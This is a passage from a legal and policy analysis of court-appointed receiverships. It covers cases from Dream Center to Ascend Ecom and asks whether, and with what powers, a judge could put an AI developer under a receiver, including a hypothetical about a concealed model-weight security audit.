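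A private creditor, not a regulator, asked for the Dream Center receivership. Digital Media Solutions, which sold colleges the names of prospective students, said Dream Center Education Holdings owed it more than $250,000 (Unglesbee 2019, *How buying the Art Institutes brought Dream Center to the brink*). A federal judge in northern Ohio appointed Mark Dottore as receiver on January 18, 2019.

Dream Center, a nonprofit, had bought three chains of colleges in 2017: Argosy University, South University and the Art Institutes. By late December 2018 it owed $41 million, which it blamed on falling enrollment and higher costs than expected (The Orange County Register's *As Art Institutes and Argosy University enter receivership, what's next?* (2019)). Dottore couldn't follow Sunwest's route because a college that files for bankruptcy becomes ineligible for federal student aid.

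He also arrived after Dream Center had given up a large part of the business. It had agreed to transfer eight Art Institutes and most of South University's colleges to another nonprofit, with Studio Enterprise providing services to the schools. Dottore sued in February, claiming that the contracts let Studio "strip DCEH of all its valuable business assets" (Higher Ed Dive, 2019) and that the U.S. Department of Education had forced Dream Center to sign by threatening to cut off all funding. Dottore and Studio later settled, so no court ruled on his claims.

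The department also controlled most of the cash. It provided $51 million to the three chains in January and early February, and Dottore had to account for the money. He told the department that he faced a "dire cash situation", according to *Dream Center Receiver Says DeVos-Blessed Studio Enterprise Is Taking Money for Nothing* in Republic Report, an advocacy site critical of the industry.

Argosy's accreditor had written to the university the day after Dottore's appointment. Accreditation matters because colleges need it to receive federal aid.

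On February 27 the U.S. Department of Education sent Dottore its *Denial of Change of Ownership* (2019). The department refused to approve Dream Center's purchase of Argosy, which had taken place more than a year earlier, and Argosy lost its federal aid. One reason was that Argosy had not paid students about $13 million of aid they were due for living expenses.

On March 7, seven weeks after his appointment, Dottore told the court that Dream Center would soon have no students. Higher Ed Dive reported that he had found buyers or transfer partners for many of the remaining colleges. Most of Argosy's campuses closed the next day, but its law school in Irvine, California, survived under a new owner.

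When the receivership ended on May 31, 2019, South University and the Art Institutes still used Dream Center's computer systems and planned to separate from them by September, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Order re Termination of Receivership as of May 31, 2019* (2019). Former students had to go to the Sixth Circuit to keep a bar order from blocking their lawsuit. They won in 2023, and Ovation later cited the ruling to the Supreme Court.

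Dottore could do little about the main problem, the loss of government money. A litigation stay can keep a lender from collecting, but it doesn't oblige a government department to keep paying. The department also had good reason to stop sending money to a university that wasn't passing it on to students. If the department had waited longer, Argosy might have had time to finish the term or find a buyer, but with enrollment falling and $41 million of debts, waiting might only have delayed the closure.

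### Alpha Telcom's payphones

An SEC receiver can also fail to save a business that doesn't depend on government money. Alpha Telcom, an Oregon company, took in at least $133 million by selling payphones to investors for up to $5,000 each and promising them 14% a year. The SEC sued in September 2001, and the court appointed Thomas Lennon as receiver. Judge Panner's *Opinion and Order*, a later account of the case for the investors, describes what happened next.

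Lennon found $476,786 in the bank and about $6 million in unpaid bills from suppliers. Wages and insurance used up most of the cash within weeks. Telephone companies that Alpha hadn't paid were wary of providing more service, and some shops had already removed the phones. Lennon cut nearly 40% of the staff, returned almost half of the vehicles and disconnected some unprofitable phones. He looked for people who could reprogram the phones to keep them competitive, but couldn't find anyone qualified who wanted a short-term job at a bankrupt company.

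Meanwhile, cell phones were destroying the payphone industry. Lennon told the court in early 2002 that Alpha couldn't keep operating much longer, and the company had closed by the end of September. He sold about 6,000 payphones for a net $397,578, or roughly $66 each.

The judge concluded that the investors' money was gone before Lennon arrived and that he could not have made the phones profitable. This seems right, since Lennon did most of what a good manager would have done and it made almost no difference.

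### What separates the cases

The most important difference is whether the business can cover its daily costs once it stops paying old debts and false returns. Victory Hills could, but Alpha Telcom's payphones lost more than $100,000 over three years, counting only direct operating costs. Argosy could cover its costs only while federal aid continued. Jay Peak stayed open for more than six years, so it must have come close to covering its costs, with some help from settlements.

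A receiver can also keep a business running more easily if it doesn't depend on the people accused of fraud. Sunwest's residents depended on the staff of their own home far more than on Harder, and Hamstreet had been there for more than three months when the SEC sued. Jay Peak could rely on Wright. Some AI developers' founders are also their leading technical experts, and those companies would be harder to run without them.

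Physical assets are useful mainly if they keep their value during a long case. A mountain and a building with 60 bedrooms will still be there in three years, and a buyer can see what they are worth. Payphones were also physical assets, but most of their value lay in contracts for good locations, and those contracts disappeared when the phones were disconnected. Madoff's trading unit similarly lost value once it stopped operating.

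A receiver can keep a business running only if regulators cooperate, or at least don't object. The Sunwest order left health regulators free to act against any home, so the rescue depended on the homes meeting the regulators' standards. Vermont could have blocked the Jay Peak sale by refusing to transfer the leases. But neither state was paying the company's bills, so letting the business continue cost the state much less than it would have cost the Education Department.

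Customers also differ in how easily they can leave and how much they could lose if the business closes. Moving a frail resident to another home is difficult and sometimes dangerous, which gives a receiver time. A skier can choose another mountain next winter, but losing a season pass is a fairly small risk. Someone choosing a university has much more to lose if it closes halfway through the degree.

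Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the two successes had nearly all of them and the two failures had few. The cases are also not a random sample. Receivers don't usually publicize closing a business after three months, whereas Sunwest is well known partly because its advisers won an industry award and publicized the result.

### How little anyone has measured

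There seems to be no public dataset showing how many operating businesses have entered federal receivership, how many survived or what their receivers cost. *SEC Enforcement*, a 2002 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covered 10 recommendations of receivers, seven cases of SEC oversight and interviews with three receivers. It assessed the SEC's procedures, not whether the businesses survived.

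After reviewing its own cases, the SEC reported that a receiver, "where appropriate", improves its ability to recover money for investors. That may be true, but the agency tends to ask for receivers when it expects to find something worth recovering, so higher recoveries in those cases wouldn't prove that the receivers caused them.

The percentage investors get back is also a poor guide to how well someone ran the business. Investors in Medical Capital, a California investment firm with only $2.9 million in cash, recovered about 40 cents on the dollar, the same as Sunwest's first payment. Most of the money came from banks and brokerages, according to InvestmentNews' *Seven-year MedCap Capital Holdings Ponzi case is over*. The article says Ponzi scheme victims have historically received five to ten cents, but gives no source.

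Costs are no better documented, but individual cases show how much they can matter. In Alpha Telcom, the final bills from Lennon and his professionals came to about $1.31 million, and he estimated that less than $500,000 would be left for thousands of investors. Lennon also paid himself about $256,000 in fees before the court approved them. He began doing this in November 2001, and nobody noticed until 2009, when his lawyers looked into another of his receiverships. Court supervision is supposed to catch such payments, but a judge who sees only the fee applications may not know what the receiver has already paid out.

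A common format for final accountings, which the SEC's inspector general wanted, would help researchers compare receivers. If courts also asked receivers whether the business was still open and how many people it employed, researchers wouldn't have to read thousands of pages of court filings for each case.

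## Whether existing law would allow a receiver over an AI developer

An AI developer that sells shares is subject to the same antifraud laws as any other company that sells them. If it lied to raise money, a federal judge could put it into receivership, but it is much less certain that a judge would. Most companies in SEC receiverships were losing or misusing investors' money, while a leading AI developer is more likely to be spending it on the computers it said it would buy. No court in the cases below put a receiver over an AI developer, so this section applies existing law rather than describing settled practice.

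### Possible plaintiffs and violations

The most plausible plaintiffs against a developer are these:

| Plaintiff | Possible violation | Main obstacle to a receiver |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | False or misleading statements to investors | The receivership has to benefit investors |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive or unfair treatment of customers | Limits on recovering money since 2021 |
| Justice Department | Antitrust violations | Courts may prefer a break-up plan, as in *American Tobacco* |
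| State attorney general | Misuse of charitable assets | Few developers hold any, and state law governs |
| Investors or lenders | Fraud, or an unpaid loan | Someone who only wants a debt paid needs collateral or a judgment |

### The case for yes

No rule exempts AI developers, including private ones. The main antifraud provisions, section 17(a) of the Securities Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, cover private sales of securities as well as public offerings. They also cover less familiar contracts that startups use. GenesisAI, a startup the SEC sued in August 2026, had sold investors "simple agreements for future equity", which promise shares later if the company raises more money or is sold. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) treated these agreements as securities because they convert into preferred shares.

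Developers raise so much money that a single false statement could affect billions of dollars. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion by May 2025, according to *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) by OpenAI, its rival. A developer that files with the SEC to sell shares to the public is also liable for false statements in those filings.

The false statement could be about safety or security. The SEC would have to show that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. That should be possible for a claim about protecting model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without paying for its development. The claim would also have to be specific enough to be true or false, such as "outside auditors found no way to copy our weights." A statement like "we take safety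 seriously" is too vague to be fraud.

There is some precedent in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. In July 2024 a New York judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue one about a statement on the company's website describing its password rules and access controls. The SEC had not asked for a receiver, and it dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

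### The case for no

The SEC cannot sue a company for being dangerous. A developer could tell its investors that its next model might help someone build a biological weapon, release the model anyway, and commit no securities fraud. The SEC's case weakens as a developer discloses more about the risks, so a receivership based on securities fraud would suit a developer that hides a modest danger better than one that openly creates a serious danger.

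A judge also has many milder options when a company is solvent and has a working board. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how the SEC has used them against technology companies. Theranos, a blood-testing company, had raised more than $700 million by exaggerating what its machines could do. In a 2018 settlement its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, gave up voting control, returned 18.9 million shares, paid $500,000 and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company. Nikola, a truck maker whose founder had misled investors about its prototypes, paid a $125 million penalty.

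Holmes's settlement is especially relevant because it took control from a founder without giving it to a receiver. The remedy did not save Theranos, which closed about six months later. A receiver would probably have failed too, because the product did not work.

*Gordon* also requires a plain showing that property is in danger. Barton's spending easily met that standard, but a developer that spends investors' money on chips and salaries is doing what it promised, even if it lied about something else. If the receivership drives away researchers and customers, the investors it is supposed to help will own shares in a weaker company.

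These objections are strong, but all except the argument about danger concern whether a judge should use the power, not whether the judge has it. The argument about danger does limit the power, because without a violation there is no lawsuit for a receivership to support. The strength of the other objections depends on the facts. A board that has lied to investors, ignored a court order or let money disappear can't expect a judge to prefer a milder remedy just because the company is solvent. The arguments in favor show that a receivership is possible, but they don't give a judge much reason to order one.

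### Two startups that had already stopped

GenesisAI ran an online marketplace for other companies' AI models, so it was not a developer itself. Between December 2019 and December 2024 it raised more than $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people, mostly through crowdfunding. Its founder, Archil Cheishvili, forecast revenue of $250 million for 2024, but actual revenue was about $40,000, most of it from a bulk email tool. He set the company's $204 million valuation himself by comparing GenesisAI with much more advanced businesses.

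GenesisAI and Cheishvili settled without admitting anything. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), both accepted a permanent injunction, subject to the court's approval, and Cheishvili agreed to pay about $109,000 in forfeited profits, interest and penalties. The settlement did not include a receiver, and the complaint's summary of the relief the SEC sought did not mention one. GenesisAI had announced in January 2025 that it would stop developing products, so a receiver would have had no business to run and perhaps too little money to justify the fees.

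The case is still useful to a lawyer planning a suit against a real developer, because the SEC alleged only negligence. Section 17(a)(2) doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive, so a developer could violate the law by repeating an outdated security claim without checking it. However, a judge would have less reason to remove managers who had only been careless.

Nate, a shopping app, is closer to the popular idea of an AI fraud. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million in private funding rounds by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help. The SEC and federal prosecutors say that contractors in the Philippines and later Romania placed the orders by hand, and that the real automation rate was "effectively zero".

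The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025 but not his company, Nate. It asked for injunctions, forfeiture of profits, penalties and a ban on his serving as an officer or director, but not a receiver, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Nate had closed in January 2023 and handed its assets to someone to sell for its creditors, a procedure under California law that needs no judge. Investors lost tens of millions of dollars, according to The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing-Related Securities Fraud* (2025).

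Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges. Quinn Emanuel wrote in June 2026 that his was the first case over false AI claims to head for trial instead of settling, and that both the civil and criminal cases were at an early stage. A verdict could clarify how false a claim about AI must be to count as fraud, but not when a judge should appoint a receiver over an AI company, because Nate no longer exists.

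These cases show that a false claim about AI is not enough by itself to make the SEC ask for a receiver. The agency may still consider receivers suitable for AI companies, since it reached both of these companies too late for a receiver to be of much use.

### Ascend Ecom and the FTC's powers

The FTC got a receiver over a group of companies that advertised AI. Ascend Ecom sold people online stores, usually for $30,000 to $80,000, and promised to run them on Amazon or Walmart. From about 2023, it claimed in its sales pitch that AI powered the business. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million and that the two founders, William Basta and Jeremy Leung, had kept most of the money.

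In September 2024 the FTC filed its case under seal. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), the agency asked for an asset freeze, a receiver and immediate access to the offices. It described five companies with the same owners, addresses and staff, at least 16 bank accounts, and about $4.3 million that had moved among them. A preliminary injunction in February 2025 named Stephen Donell as receiver.

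The founders and companies agreed to settle in June 2025. The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) provided for a $25 million judgment and barred them from falsely claiming that AI would make customers' businesses more profitable. Besides the five companies, the receivership estate included any other company that had done business related to the scheme and that Donell determined one of the defendants owned or controlled. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, requires the judge to find that investors' money reached or benefited each company.

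AI was part of Ascend's advertising but had little to do with the reason for the receivership. The FTC alleged that the scheme was still running, that the money was disappearing, and that the owners kept changing the companies' names. It could have requested a receiver on the same grounds for a company that sold vending machines. GenesisAI and Nate had emphasized their AI more, but they had no ongoing business for a receiver to stop.

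*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) would make it harder for the FTC to put an AI developer into receivership. The FTC had won $1.27 billion from a payday lender's owner under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that section 13(b) authorizes orders to stop a practice but not orders to return the money it earned.

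The FTC can still recover customers' money under section 19. It can sue straight away if the company broke one of the FTC's formal rules. Otherwise it must first win a case in its own administrative system, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In Ascend, the FTC could sue straight away because it has a rule about selling business opportunities. In a 2023 case about worthless health plans, the Eleventh Circuit held that section 19 also allows an asset freeze and a receiver.

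An AI developer doesn't normally sell business opportunities, so the FTC would need another rule. One candidate is a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which Congress told the FTC to enforce as if it were a rule. It could apply to a chatbot company that hides its charges or makes canceling difficult. If the FTC could show only that a developer had exaggerated its safety testing, it would probably have to rely on section 13(b). It could argue that a receiver was necessary to stop the deception, but not that the receiver was preserving money for refunds, the usual reason for appointing one. An order to stop making the claim would be an obvious alternative.

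### State attorneys general and OpenAI's charitable assets

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they have a claim against OpenAI that does not involve investors. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

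About sixty nonprofits, foundations and labor groups objected to OpenAI's restructuring. In *Petition for Attorney General Action*, Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues (2025) asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate and sue. They wanted a court to block the restructuring, order a full accounting, value the charitable assets at no less than $97.4 billion, and transfer them to independent charities. They did not request a receiver, although the transfer would have changed control of OpenAI more permanently than a receivership.

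In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him under pressure from staff and investors. Blackwell and colleagues concluded that the board could not protect the charity's assets. A plaintiff seeking a receiver would make the same kind of argument, because if the board could not protect the assets, a court could not rely on it to carry out a milder order.

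OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in May 2025, writing that the board had since added five independent directors and adopted stronger rules on conflicts of interest. They wrote that the charity's main asset was its stake in the business, that nobody had diverted it, and that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring that OpenAI was no longer planning. The last point was accurate but slightly unfair, because the petitioners had filed nearly a month before OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. That announcement came only ten days before the lawyers' answer.

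Others made different requests. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. The advocacy group Public Citizen urged them to dissolve the nonprofit and put its assets to charitable use.

Bonta did not sue. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose the revised plan, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

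- The nonprofit appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.
- Bonta's office gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission, and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also cleared the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither state took control from OpenAI's managers. California's terms amount to light monitoring and leave the power to stop a release with people inside OpenAI. Bonta can go to court in San Francisco if OpenAI breaks the agreement, and his promise not to object depends on the company having told him the truth.

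A California judge could appoint a receiver in such a case, because state law allows one where necessary to preserve a party's property or rights. In 2018, a judge removed the directors of several nonprofits using the Wounded Warriors name and appointed a receiver over the organizations. Under the memorandum, a receiver over OpenAI's nonprofit would acquire its right to choose the business's directors. The receiver could therefore change the leadership of the whole company without taking over its offices or bank accounts.

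Where a charity controls an AI developer, a state receivership is probably the least disruptive way to put the developer under a court's control. However, the federal law that extends a receiver's authority to other districts wouldn't apply to a state receivership. This approach is also of little use against developers that no charity controls. Anthropic and xAI, for example, did not start as charities.

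### What Musk asked for

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in federal court over the same move toward profit. California had refused to let him sue in the attorney general's name, so he brought his own claims, including breach of charitable trust.

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk said he wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reported. The two men would also have had to give the charity the equity and other benefits they had received, according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*. The injunction Musk described, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's amended notice of remedies* (2026), would also have reversed the restructuring and made OpenAI honor its founding commitments to safety and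 open research.

None of these requests was for a receiver, although Musk's lawyers cited the 2018 Wounded Warriors case. A court that ordered OpenAI to put safety first would have needed someone to check that the company obeyed, and a monitor would have been the natural choice.

The judge never had to choose a remedy. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on May 18 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors took about two hours and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Their verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies in which as much as $150 billion was at stake, according to Ruwitch (2026). The case did not settle whether a court could appoint a receiver, but it shows that even a very rich private plaintiff can lose before the court chooses a remedy.

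### A hypothetical: the hidden security audit

Suppose an AI developer called Halden privately sells $10 billion of new shares at a valuation of $100 billion. In its presentation to investors, Halden says that outside auditors found no way to copy its model weights. In fact, the auditors had given Halden a failing grade two months earlier, after copying the weights without setting off an alarm. The chief executive knew this, but the board did not.

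By the time a whistleblower goes to the SEC, Halden has spent $6 billion of the money through a subsidiary that is building a data center and $1 billion through a research subsidiary in Britain. The other $3 billion is in the bank. A third subsidiary, which sells a phone app, received none of the money. Halden can pay its debts, and nobody has stolen from it.

The violation is the easiest part to prove. The statement was specific and false, and it concerned the company's most valuable asset. The audit report would establish most of the SEC's case, and the chief executive's knowledge of the report would support a charge of deliberate fraud.

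The SEC would next have to connect the lawsuit to some property. It would seek Halden's gains from the fraud, which *Liu* limits to net profits. Halden would argue that it spent $7 billion on legitimate business expenses, leaving at most $3 billion in dispute. The SEC could answer that a half-built data center is an asset the company still owns. Under either argument, billions of dollars may belong to investors.

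Showing that the property is in danger is harder, because the cash is safe and construction is going ahead. The SEC's best argument would be that the model's weights are poorly secured and could be stolen. Halden would still have its copy after a theft, but it would no longer be the only company able to sell access to the model, and its shares would be worth less. In Barton's case, the Fifth Circuit counted neglect as a threat to half-developed land. Extending that reasoning to poorly secured weights is sensible but would be new, and the argument would be strongest for a model that Halden had trained with the $10 billion.

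The SEC would probably fail to show that lesser remedies were inadequate, as the Fifth Circuit's *Netsphere* test requires. Once the directors learned of the audit, they could dismiss the chief executive, tell investors the truth and hire a security firm. A judge could order repairs by a deadline, appoint a monitor to test them and freeze the $3 billion. Halden has never disobeyed a court, which would make it harder for the SEC to argue that such orders would not work.

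A judge in the Ninth Circuit, which includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, might have more freedom to appoint a receiver. In a 2009 case brought by a lender, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals said there was no precise formula for the decision. It listed danger to the property, the adequacy of other remedies and the plaintiff's chance of winning as factors to weigh, so a judge there could appoint a receiver even if one factor weighed against it.

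The balance of burdens also favors Halden. The new investors own 10% of the company. If honest disclosure of the audit would have lowered its value by 5%, they overpaid by $500 million. If a receivership then drove away enough staff and customers to cut the value by a fifth, their stake would lose about $1.9 billion more, nearly four times what the fraud cost them. These percentages are invented, and a theft of the weights might cost investors far more than either loss. But the SEC would need a convincing answer to this calculation, because it can only ask for relief that benefits investors. A receivership would also hurt Halden's customers and its other shareholders.

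If the judge appointed a receiver, the estate could include the parent company and the data-center and British subsidiaries, since investors' money reached all three. It is less clear whether it could include the app subsidiary, which received no cash but may have benefited if its app runs on a model that the money paid for. A judge who wanted to keep the receivership narrow could leave that subsidiary out.

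On these facts, a judge should choose a monitor. The answer would change if the directors were part of the deception, for example if they approved the false statement and refused to make repairs, then deleted audit files that a judge had ordered the company to keep and sent $500 million to a business that the chief executive owns.

| Step | The board was deceived and acts | The board took part |
|---|---|---|
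| Violation | Very likely | Very likely |
| Property in danger | Arguable, because of the weights | Yes, because cash is also leaving |
| Lesser remedies | A monitor and new management could work | Inadequate, since the directors have already disobeyed the court |
| Balance of burdens | Against a receiver | Closer, because leaving the directors in charge is also costly |
| Affiliates | None needed | The parent, the two subsidiaries that received money, and possibly the chief executive's business |
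| Likely result | Monitor | Receiver |

The security failure is equally serious in both versions, so the different outcomes result from the missing money and the broken court order. A developer with dangerously poor security but directors who obey the court would therefore probably keep its management.

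## What a receiver could do with an AI developer's models and research

If a judge put an AI developer into receivership because its directors had lied to investors and then disobeyed the court, the receiver would control nearly everything the company does, including the training and release of its models. A receiver in an SEC case is there to protect investors' money, so whether the public would be safer depends on what the receiver may lawfully use that control for.

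### What custody could achieve

Under an order like the one in Par Funding, the receiver would replace the chief executive and directors on the first day and take over the offices and bank accounts. At an AI developer, the receiver would also get the accounts with the cloud providers that rent out computing power, and the administrator credentials that let their holder decide who can copy or run the model weights. With those, the receiver could cut off everyone who doesn't need access, postpone a release, or shut down a model that customers already use.

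Training is easy to stop because it is so expensive. A large training run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Under a spending limit like StraightPath's $10,000, an AI developer's next training run would need the judge's approval. A fine is much weaker, because managers can pay it and keep training.

The receiver could also question employees under oath and read internal test results and reports of security failures. A safety regulator could act on anything the receiver shared, because the litigation stay doesn't stop regulators.

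People who resist a receiver can go to jail. Martin Armstrong, a financial adviser whom the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued in 1999, failed to give a receiver about $15 million in gold, rare coins and antiquities. He said he didn't have them, but the judge held him in contempt and jailed him for about seven years. An executive who kept a private copy of the weights could also be jailed.

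### What the receiver has to protect

A receiver could stop dangerous work but might not be allowed to. The receiver's duty is to preserve the estate's value for investors and creditors. *Gordon* requires a receivership to serve a legitimate end, which in an SEC case is stopping the securities violation and repaying its victims. The chance that a model will hurt strangers isn't enough by itself to justify halting valuable research or turning down the best offer for a model. The receiver needs a reason that a judge can accept, such as a lack of money or a law that forbids the work.

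Take Halden again, the imaginary developer worth $100 billion. Suppose it needs another $2 billion to finish a training run, and the finished model would add $6 billion to its value. There is also a 1% chance that the model will cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Halden can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, however much damage it does, so finishing the run looks very different to the receiver and to the public:

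| | Receivership estate | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Value the model adds | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Cost of finishing it | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 1% chance of disaster | −$1 billion | −$10 billion |
| Result | $3 billion gain | $6 billion loss |

The receiver has a financial reason to finish the run even though the public would be better off without it. Nobody could estimate such a risk this precisely, and the table leaves out the benefits to the model's users. But the same conflict arises whenever a disaster could cost more than the company has.

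Ordinary managers have this incentive too, and a few developers have adopted rules to counteract it, such as the mission-first rule in OpenAI's agreement with California. A receiver who replaced OpenAI's directors on behalf of defrauded investors might be less free to put safety first than the directors were. The judge would need to say in the appointment order whether the receiver takes on the directors' duty under that rule.

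The conflict gets worse when the receiver starts selling assets. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, written by two lawyers, discusses what a bankrupt AI company could sell. Besides its models, it has years of Slack messages, code repositories and engineers' notes, which other developers want as training data. At a leading developer, those records could describe dangerous experiments or unfixed security weaknesses.

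Because a model can be copied, a receiver might raise more money by licensing it to five companies than by selling it to one. All five would then have to guard the weights. Export controls and the government's review of foreign investment could exclude some foreign buyers. The receiver would find it harder to refuse an American buyer that offered the most money but was careless about security.

The receiver could rarely justify deleting the weights, since they may be the estate's most valuable asset and also evidence. Regulators have required companies to delete models, however. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models built from the photos of users the company had allegedly deceived. The FTC objected to how the company had used the photos, not to what the models could do.

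Investors and the public have more similar interests in security, because a stolen copy would make the weights less valuable. The receiver would need the company's own engineers to protect the weights, so copying the Par Funding clause that dismissed every employee would be a serious mistake. Courts also can't make researchers stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A receiver could offer bonuses with the judge's approval, but some researchers won't want to spend a year waiting for permission to do their work.

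In practice, a receiver would have more freedom than the duty to investors implies. Examining a company for 60 days before approving any large expense is ordinary prudence. A judge can consider the public interest, as the Supreme Court did in *American Tobacco*, and investors who objected to a delay would have trouble appealing. A temporary pause in research is therefore realistic. Permanently ending profitable research, against the wishes of the investors the receiver is protecting, would need support from a law other than securities law.

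### California's prisons

Some receivers are appointed to protect people. In 2006 a federal judge, Thelton Henderson, put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons in a case brought by Marciano Plata and other prisoners.

The prisoners had sued in 2001 under section 1983 of title 42, a federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. They relied on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that officials violate it if they are deliberately indifferent to prisoners' serious medical needs. California settled in 2002 and promised reforms but didn't carry them out. Henderson found in 2005 that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six to seven days.

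Henderson looked mainly at whether prisoners faced grave and immediate harm and whether milder remedies had failed or would be futile. He gave the receiver, Robert Sillen, the powers that the head of the prison system had held over medical care. Sillen didn't have to protect anyone's investment. When low pay made it hard to hire medical staff, Henderson waived state rules so Sillen could raise salaries.

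California later tried to end the receivership. It argued that the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which limits court orders about prison conditions to what is necessary, ruled out receivers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2010.

*Plata* shows that a federal receiver can do more than look after property. A receiver's job depends on the violation, so if the violation endangers people, the receiver's job is to end the danger. This reasoning also applies to an AI developer, but the Eighth Amendment doesn't, because it restricts governments. It protects prisoners because the state has locked them up and they can't find their own doctors.

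A private developer would therefore have to break some other law that protects the public, and a court would need the power to order compliance, not just impose a fine. Current AI laws provide little basis for such an order. The main sanction under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A state might instead sue for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers a whole community, and ask for a receiver to end the conduct. It would then have to persuade a judge that a model is a nuisance even though it hasn't yet hurt anyone.

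Another difference is that California's taxpayers paid for better prison medicine, whereas the cost of a safety halt in an SEC case would fall on the investors the lawsuit was meant to benefit.

### Nursing homes

States have laws specifically for nursing home receiverships. In Illinois, the health department can ask a court to appoint a receiver if a home has no license, if it is about to close without arrangements for its residents, or if there is an emergency. The statute defines an emergency as a threat to a resident's health, safety or welfare that the home is unwilling or unable to correct. The department doesn't have to prove fraud. It can also send in a monitor instead of seeking a receiver.

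Kansas also allows a receiver over an insolvent home. It used this law in March 2018, after Skyline Healthcare, a New Jersey company, ran short of money to operate 15 homes in the state. Federal law provides a similar remedy, called temporary management, for homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients. The temporary manager stays while the home either corrects its violations or closes in an orderly way.

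These statutes cover only care homes, so they provide no legal authority over an AI developer. They are much more useful as a model for lawmakers, although a nursing-home receiver has an easier job. Inspectors know what adequate care looks like, and the receiver usually protects residents by keeping the home open. At an AI developer, protecting the public might mean stopping the company's main work, and experts disagree about which work is dangerous.

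### Section 959(b)

An SEC receiver already has one firm reason to put safety ahead of profit. Under section 959(b) of title 28, a federal receiver must operate property in line with the valid laws of the state where it is located, just as its owner would have to. Willfully failing to do so is a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

The Supreme Court relied partly on this provision in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986). A bankrupt waste-oil company's trustee wanted to abandon property contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, because cleaning it up would cost more than it was worth. The Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. It excluded speculative future harms, and many of the harms people fear from AI models are speculative in that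 sense.

Section 959(b) would matter most where a state already imposes duties on developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A receiver in San Francisco couldn't ignore the framework to save money, but could amend it by publishing the reasons, as the old managers could have. It is uncertain which state's law would apply if the researchers work in California but the weights are on servers in Texas.

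OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal rules based on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The rules would require developers to secure unreleased weights and would replace state laws on the same risks. Section 959(b) covers only state law, but a receiver would have to obey the federal rules anyway.

OpenAI also wants a federal body to evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend precautions, without the power to block a release. Under this proposal, a receiver would decide whether to release a model that the federal evaluators considered unsafe, while owing a duty to investors who would profit from the release.

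### Rented computers and copies abroad

If a developer trains its models on rented computers, its receiver takes over the rental contract but doesn't own the computers. The receiver can stop using them, but the estate may still owe the remaining payments. The cloud provider may also store copies of the developer's models for its own customers to use. A judge could forbid the provider to share those copies, but the provider could cite its own rights under the contract.

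Cloud companies already influence what happens to the models they host. In June 2026 Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned U.S. officials about a way to misuse Anthropic's model Fable 5. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that such companies may become "quasi-regulators" of advanced AI. A receiver who knew little about the technology would depend heavily on them.

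Copies of a model in other countries could be easier to control than Stanford's foreign assets, because a receiver with the developer's administrator credentials might lock a copy on an Irish server within minutes, without first asking an Irish court for recognition. But if the managers of the Irish subsidiary had sole control of the copy, or an Irish court had appointed its own liquidator, the receiver would have the same difficulties as in Stanford. No receiver can recall weights that the developer has published or a thief has copied.

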